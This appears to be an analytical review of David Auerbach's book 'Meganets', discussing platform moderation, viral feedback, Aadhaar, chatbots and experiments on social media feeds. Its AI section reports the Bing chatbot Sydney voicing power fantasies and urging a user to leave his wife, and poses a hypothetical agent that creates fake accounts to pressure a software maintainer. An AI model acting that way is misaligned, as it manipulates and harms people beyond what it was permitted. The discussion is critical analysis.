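Auerbach describes the advertising ban inaccurately. *Facebook's Election Advertising Restrictions* (Bolden, 2020) reports that Facebook blocked only new political ads from 27 October to 3 November, then suspended all political ads from 4 November. Older ads could run until election day, and Facebook's *October 7 2020 Press Call Transcript* (2020) explains that this gave journalists and fact-checkers a chance to examine them. The correct version still supports Auerbach's point about velocity, because Facebook was worried about ads that appeared too late for anyone to check. But Facebook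 also restricted ads by content, rejecting those that claimed victory before the official results (*Facebook bans political ads after end of voting on election day*, Los Angeles Times, 2020).

The forwarding limit applied only to Messenger, where from September 2020 users could forward a message to at most five people or groups at a time. The company's announcement, *Introducing a Forwarding Limit on Messenger* (Sullivan, 2020), presents the limit as a way to slow misinformation and as part of making messaging more private. A general limit doesn't require anyone to read private messages, so Facebook might have preferred it even if its filters had been excellent. In July 2025 the company relaxed the limit for most people and kept it for certain accounts, such as those that had behaved suspiciously. That distinction is finer than Auerbach's argument would suggest, though it still depends on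 how an account behaves and not on whether its messages are true.

Auerbach makes one exception, for child sexual abuse material. He told Sklar in *Episode 282* that companies can make progress against it because almost everyone agrees that it is unacceptable. It also helps that programs can recognize copies of known images. False claims are harder to control because people can reword them endlessly and disagree about which ones are false.

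The Taboo interviewer suggested that a company could suppress a narrative by banning influencers, without checking every post or acting against ordinary users. In many networks, a few members have an enormous number of connections and most have very few, so removing members at random does little damage. But removing the best-connected members, or hubs, can break up the whole network, just as closing Chicago's O'Hare airport disrupts flights across North America.

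Auerbach replied that a network can regrow around other members when it loses a hub. He added that China still has plenty of dissent after decades of work by an army of censors. The remaining dissent is evidence that suppression is incomplete, but not that it fails. A reader of the interview pointed out that censors can tolerate small pockets of dissent and intervene only when one is about to spread widely. GameStop would have been a better example for Auerbach. Few people had heard of Gill before the stock took off, so a censor would not have known to remove him. Banning hubs works best against a narrative whose promoters are already famous.

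### Narrative bunkers

Auerbach worries less about censorship than about groups becoming invisible to one another. He calls such groups "narrative bunkers", parts of the internet where people share a view of the world that nobody inside questions. Recommendation programs help build them without anyone intending it. If people respond most to posts they agree with, a program that maximizes responses will show them more of those posts, and then more of the people who write them. Each group develops its own jargon, which outsiders find harder and harder to follow.

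One of Auerbach's examples is the theory that planners who want shops and workplaces within a 15-minute walk secretly intend to stop people from leaving their neighborhoods. He told Koetsier that the theory never spread as widely as the American dispute over gas stoves but kept its believers, because online groups have no natural selection to weed out bad ideas.

It isn't clear how Auerbach expects the bunkers to affect politics. He told Koetsier that there would be less conflict because groups would not understand one another or know that the others existed. But in *What is the Meganet?* (Little, 2023), he says he is regularly reminded that some people disagree with him about the nature of reality, and that this provokes tremendous anxiety. People who keep encountering opposing views are not isolated from them. Both could happen to different people, but he supports the idea with anecdotes,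 and finding out which is more common would require measuring what people see.

### Changing the rules

The comparison with the weather is weakest when applied to the network's rules. Kristian objects to Auerbach calling Facebook as autonomous as the weather, the tides and plate tectonics. No law of nature requires Facebook to rank posts by algorithm instead of showing them chronologically, or to keep all its users' data forever. It chose to do these things because they make money, and it could go back to something like its 2007 version. Auerbach calls Messenger's forwarding limit an artificial constraint, but Kristian thinks the limit proves that Facebook has a choice, since Messenger without one is just as artificial.

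The leaked documents mostly support Kristian. According to Nieman Lab, Facebook's researchers had found ways to reduce the spread of conspiracy theories and incitement to violence, but executives often declined to use them. Kristian also mentions that the company decided against demoting some posts that users considered "bad for the world", because doing so reduced engagement. This is hard to reconcile with Auerbach's claim to Sklar that the problem comes from inability, not from a lack of will or a financial motive.

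However, a company that can change what billions of people see may still not get the result it wants. After the 2016 election, Facebook began showing people less news, including news from reputable publishers. Traffic to sites such as BuzzFeed and Mashable collapsed, according to Hachette Book Group, while polarizing posts and misinformation kept spreading in other ways.

Auerbach concedes that a meganet would die if everyone agreed to ban it or shut it down, but he thinks the world lacks the collective will. Changing Facebook, however, does not require worldwide agreement. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and could order a chronological feed himself, though the choice would be unattractive because he might lose users and a lot of money.

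The owners of online games have similar powers. In 2017, during Venezuela's economic collapse, many unemployed Venezuelans earned a living by collecting gold in the game RuneScape and selling it to other players for real money. The game creates new gold as people play, so their work increased the supply and pushed up prices. Some players responded by calling for Venezuelans to be kept apart from everyone else. The Taboo reviewer and Law & Liberty both call the price rises hyperinflation, which economists usually define as prices rising by at least 50% a month, but neither gives a rate.

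Neither the other players nor Jagex, the company that runs the game, could control the prices. Jagex could not easily tell a Venezuelan earning a living from a teenager with a lot of free time, but it could change the rules for everyone. In January 2008, it had limited how unequal a trade between two players could be, to stop people from selling gold. Many players hated the limit because it also prevented gifts and ordinary bargains, and Jagex removed it in 2011 after a vote. In 2005, a disease that Blizzard had designed for one part of its game World of Warcraft escaped through players' pets and spread to crowded cities. Blizzard took the more drastic step of ending the outbreak with a hard reset, which fits poorly with Auerbach's definition, according to which nobody ever resets a meganet.

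Cryptocurrencies are his best case, because they have no owner who can change the rules alone. In 2010 somebody exploited a bug to create about 185 billion bitcoins, although the system is supposed to stop at 21 million. Users adopted corrected software within hours, but Auerbach points out that they were few at the time and nearly all agreed. In the much larger Ethereum network, most users later accepted a change that reversed a theft, but a minority refused and kept the old version running as a separate currency. If users were evenly divided, nobody could settle the matter.

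### Aadhaar and China's social credit system

Aadhaar gives each resident of India a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints and other biometric data. Its founders announced it in 2010, partly to help poor people open bank accounts and use public services. Auerbach told Sklar that the government itself records little more than identity, but private companies attach their own data to the number, so the combined profile can grow far beyond the official database. When something goes wrong, the government blames the companies.

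People who depend on their Aadhaar number have the least control. Publishers Weekly repeats the book's report that several people died after officials denied rations or medical care to those missing from the database. Kristian, who is otherwise critical, agrees with Auerbach here and repeats a security analyst's remark that you can deactivate Facebook but not your Aadhaar.

These failures are serious, but they have little to do with virality. A clerk who turns someone away because a record is missing is relying on a rigid database, which is closer to Auerbach's earlier complaint about forcing people into categories. Law & Liberty quotes him as calling Aadhaar a meganet because it can grow without limit as more services connect to it. By that standard, any widely used identity number could qualify, even without the rapid feedback that was supposed to make meganets new. The Indian government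 can also change the rules. Ram Sewak Sharma, one of Aadhaar's architects, points out that the law protects the data and that the Supreme Court has restricted how others may use the number.

Auerbach contrasts Aadhaar with China's social credit system, which blacklists people and companies that break official rules and can stop them from traveling or taking out loans. According to Law & Liberty, he does not think the Chinese system follows the meganet model, because officials stand outside the systems they monitor, which limits the feedback. The Chinese government has therefore kept more control by giving users less influence, though someone on a blacklist finds the system just as hard to change as a meganet.

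## AI in meganets and Auerbach's proposals for restraint

*Meganets* came out in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT, and interviewers asked Auerbach about chatbots. He said that chatbots, like Facebook, escape control because their behavior depends on masses of people whom no company can supervise. These interviews give his views as of 2023. The latest issues of his newsletter, *Auerstack*, listed on Reletter are about Homer, Nabokov and the novelist John Crowley.

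### Sydney and the training data

Sydney was Microsoft's internal name for the chatbot it added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. In long conversations, the chatbot described fantasies of gaining power and releasing nuclear codes, declared love, and advised one user to leave his wife. Auerbach told The Free Press that it could not have come up with the fantasies without "our very own nightmares of AI taking over".

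For a century, people have written stories about machines turning on their makers. If a user asks a chatbot about its darkest desires, it is likely to answer like a machine in one of those stories. Journalists then write about the frightening answer, and the next chatbot learns from their articles too. Auerbach told Koetsier that this is the same kind of feedback that drove up GameStop's share price.

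Chatbots, however, have the volume of a meganet without much of its velocity, because their feedback loop is much slower. GameStop's buyers reacted to one another within minutes, whereas an article about Sydney has no effect until a company trains another model. The company can also leave the article out of the training data or train the model to answer differently. Auerbach says that people change systems like ChatGPT just by using them, but a conversation with a chatbot doesn't by itself alter the model for the next user.

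The loop could still matter, because articles about Sydney are a tiny part of what a model learns from but a much larger part of what it learns about chatbots. Microsoft limited conversations to five questions at a time, since the strangest answers came late in long ones, and it did this without waiting for a new model. This was the kind of non-targeted measure Auerbach recommends, and it didn't require anyone to find the frightening stories in the data.

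Auerbach also told Little that he expected AI to make writing more uniform and push people towards a more limited language, because the majority voice shapes what AI produces.

### Hallucinations and audits

Auerbach writes that nobody can check that everything fed into ChatGPT is true, much less rule out hallucinations, the false statements that a language model presents as fact. If a model learned from a trillion words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 33,000 years to read them all. Facebook's 35,000 safety and security workers would need most of a year to read the text, and checking it would take far longer.

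But a model trained only on true statements could still hallucinate. In an interview with Sklar, Auerbach mentioned an AI that had invented court cases. He said it had no conception of truth and was generating text by probability. This explains the invented cases better than unchecked data does, since a model that has seen thousands of real citations can make up another in the same style.

Auerbach thinks that people who insist that OpenAI stop the hallucinations are asking for control the company doesn't have. But he also told The Free Press that OpenAI had steered ChatGPT to be politically bland, and a company that can shift a model's general behavior like that can also train it to admit ignorance more often. Suppose a model doesn't know the answers to 1,000 questions. If it guesses every time, nearly all of its answers will be false. If it guesses only one time in ten, it will give about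 100 false answers, although it knows no more than before.

A more cautious model will also decline some questions it would have answered correctly. A company can reduce hallucinations overall this way, but it cannot promise that a particular answer is true. Auerbach is therefore right that OpenAI cannot just stop hallucinations, but wrong to suggest that pressing the company about them is a waste of time.

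He was equally doubtful about audits. He told IT World Canada that calls for transparency were well intentioned but that he couldn't see them succeeding, since nobody can audit Facebook or Twitter either. He described the problem as "who's got time to watch the watchmen?"

An auditor doesn't have to read every conversation, however. A random sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate how often a chatbot gives bad answers to within about one percentage point, whether it has a million conversations or a billion. Rare failures are harder to detect. If one conversation in a million goes badly wrong, a sample of 10,000 will miss the problem 99 times out of 100, even though a service with 100 million conversations a day will have about a hundred such failures in that time. Auditors can therefore compare models, but they cannot give the complete assurance that Auerbach thinks people want.

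He also took OpenAI's safety statement as an admission. Little quotes the company as saying that "there's a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that it has to learn from real-world use. Auerbach concluded that "we are all guinea pigs". That describes the users fairly, but a company that cannot foresee every problem may still be able to fix the ones it finds. Drug companies, for example, watch for side effects after a medicine goes on sale and sometimes withdraw it.

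### The comparison with Skynet

Auerbach considers meganets more dangerous than an AI like Skynet, the military computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, partly because he believes chatbots are not separate agents. He told Koetsier that they neither mean nor understand what they say, and told The Free Press that he had got ChatGPT to claim that five was not a prime number. That example is out of date, and an AI could do harm without understanding anything in the way a person does.

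The Free Press asked Auerbach about Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disregarded a false warning of an American missile attack in 1983. He did not expect anyone to give an AI unsupervised control of such weapons soon. He was more worried that an AI would misrepresent the world and convince a person to act. He also had doubts about the open letter of March 2023, in which Elon Musk and several leading AI researchers called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The signatories wanted developers to be confident that their systems were safe. Auerbach answered that developers would never reach that point and would "lie to ourselves that we have".

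Auerbach's view of chatbots applies less well to AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. Suppose someone connects an agent to the internet and tells it to get code into a public software project. The maintainer refuses the code, and the agent creates fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

This would not require any feedback among users. A single program would be acting against a stranger, and whether it understood what it was doing would matter little to the stranger. If the program said, when asked, that such pressure was wrong, Auerbach could fairly answer that it didn't mean it. That would hardly be reassuring, because the program's words would then be a poor guide to its actions.

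Auerbach could reply that the program was able to reach the maintainer only because somebody had connected it to the internet. He told The Free Press that "the problem isn't AI per se" and that trouble starts when people hook AI up to meganets. That is reasonable, but it makes an AI agent and a large network parts of the same danger without showing that the network is the greater threat.

### Four remedies

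Auerbach does not think anyone can control meganets in detail, but he thinks companies can weaken their feedback. In *Interview with David Auerbach and Review of 'Meganets'*, he says the most feasible step is probably to slow things down. A platform would temporarily move anything spreading too fast lower in people's feeds, without deleting it.

Suppose 100 people share a post and each round of sharing is 1.5 times as large as the one before. The tenth round will have about 5,800 sharers. If the platform intervenes after the fifth round so that each later round is only 0.9 times as large as the last, the tenth will have about 450. Nobody has to decide whether the post is true, but an accurate flood warning would slow down as much as a false rumor.

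His second proposal is to reduce the reach of the loudest accounts and increase the reach of quieter ones. Thousands of people can share a post from an account with a million followers in the first round, so the post spreads widely even if each later round of sharing is smaller. Reducing the account's reach makes the first round smaller.

Auerbach also wants recommendation programs to show people more varied content, which he hopes will break up narrative bunkers. He told Little that the added posts should be "randomly picked", so the company would not have to decide what is good for its users. He told Sklar that pushing a network in several directions at once might make the effects cancel out.

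For AI, Auerbach recommends selecting and filtering training data more carefully, though he thinks this works only in bulk. He told The Free Press that a developer who used only Fox News could push a model in a certain direction, but could not choose whether it sounded more like Tucker Carlson or Sean Hannity, two of the channel's presenters. Unlike his other proposals, this one requires somebody to judge the content. It also conflicts with a suggestion in *Meganets* to "pollute" data stores and AIs "with random garbage data". A random post in a feed might broaden somebody's reading, but random errors in training data seem more likely to produce wrong answers.

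### Why not moderate content?

Auerbach's objections to moderation are partly practical. He argues that people are too slow to sort good posts from bad and that machines are not accurate enough. If 500 posts in a million are hateful and a program judges 99% of all posts correctly, it will find 495 of the hateful posts but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. About 95% of the flagged posts will be harmless, and deleting them all would infuriate their authors.

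He also doubts that people could agree on the rules. "Everybody is a little bit toxic sometimes," he told Sklar, and he complained that Facebook bans some users for reasons they cannot work out while others get away with vile posts. He opposes warning labels because they make people feel persecuted and more attached to the labeled claim. Above all, he doesn't want companies to decide what is true. He told IT World Canada that it is better for nobody to have control than for somebody to have it. In his account, Facebook's blanket limits at least avoided accusations of bias.

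Auerbach concedes that slowing is only a partial fix because it won't work for things like stock trading, though he doesn't say why. A likely reason is that an hour's delay can make an order to sell shares worth much less, for instance if the price falls by a third, while a delayed post stays the same. American exchanges do, however, pause trading in a share for five minutes when its price moves too far too quickly. They did this to GameStop repeatedly in January 2021 without ending the rise.

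A reader of the Taboo interview suggested taxing trades instead. A 0.1% tax would deter a program that makes thousands of trades, each for a gain of less than 0.1%, but would hardly deter somebody who expected a share to double.

### Experiments on feeds

Auerbach writes that Facebook and TikTok have had more success with non-targeted measures than with targeting particular content, but he gives no figures. His example is TikTok, which he says loosened its recommendations after showing teenage girls too many videos promoting anorexia. Researchers have since tested several measures similar to those he proposes.

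Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built an artificial network of 500 users, each simulated by a language model. They based the users' ages, politics and interests on an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a user could write a post, share one or follow somebody. Each user's feed had ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five popular ones from other accounts. Larooij and Törnberg then changed how the program chose the posts from other accounts, and ran each version five times.

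| Change to the feed | Most followers of one user | Most reposts of one post |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | 243 |
| Newest posts first | 56 | 57 |
| Less visibility for heavily reposted posts | 132 | 121 |
| More posts from political opponents | 188 | 181 |
| More empathetic and reasoned posts | 168 | 180 |

Giving less visibility to heavily reposted posts resembles Auerbach's idea of quieting the loudest accounts, but acts on posts rather than accounts. It roughly halved the reach of the most successful post but had no measurable effect on political separation or on the advantage of more partisan users. Showing more posts from political opponents, which is similar to his call for variety, changed little because users kept engaging with people like themselves. Putting the newest posts first reduced inequality most but strengthened the link between extreme views and influence.

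In the unchanged network, about 92% of follower links were between users on the same political side. Having the program favor empathetic and reasoned posts reduced that share the most, to about 87%, and was the only change that substantially weakened the advantage of partisan users. This change requires a program to judge content, which Auerbach wanted to avoid.

Larooij and Törnberg regard their results as upper limits, because they applied each change more strongly than a company would. But half of every feed stayed the same, and simulated users may change less readily than real people. Experiments with real users have also given mixed results. Piccardi and his co-authors, reviewing earlier work, report that showing people more content from the other party reduced polarization in one experiment and increased it in another. During the 2020 American election, large experiments on Facebook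 and Instagram found no evidence that a chronological feed affected polarization.

For the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited American users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the research in 2025. The 1,256 people who finished the study installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. After three days without changes, the extension rearranged some participants' feeds for a week, while a control group kept the original order. A language model looked for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence, and marked a political post if it contained at least four.

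The extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group, which saw 91% fewer of them than its control group. Its members' feelings towards the opposing party warmed by 2.11 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Another group saw more such posts, and its members' feelings cooled by 2.48 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with about three years of change in American partisan hostility. The effects are small on the scale, though, and the interval for the first one nearly reaches zero. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards.

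This supports half of Auerbach's advice. The extension deleted nothing, and most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. But it worked by selecting particular content, and the language model identified that content with an accuracy close to the rate at which trained people agree with one another. Auerbach's claim that machines are too inaccurate for this job is therefore out of date. Mistakes also matter less when a program only moves a post down the feed. His question about who should choose the eight categories remains open, especially if a company or government chooses them.

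A post's position in the feed may also affect variety. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), researchers including some from Meta, Facebook's owner, simulated 13,835 users reading real posts from X. Adding verified news, moving it up the feed and attaching a celebrity's name to it all increased engagement with news, and moving it up had the largest effect. If people behave similarly, a few random posts at the bottom of a feed will do little for variety. However, the researchers checked only the effect of adding news against a study of real people, and engagement with news is weak evidence of whether anyone leaves a narrative bunker.

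Auerbach considers slowing fast-spreading posts the most feasible remedy, but none of these experiments tests it. They also don't test random posts or more careful selection of training data. A browser extension would be a poor way to test slowing, because it changes what one person sees while everyone else keeps sharing. A platform could instead slow a random half of its fastest-spreading posts and compare how far the two halves eventually spread.
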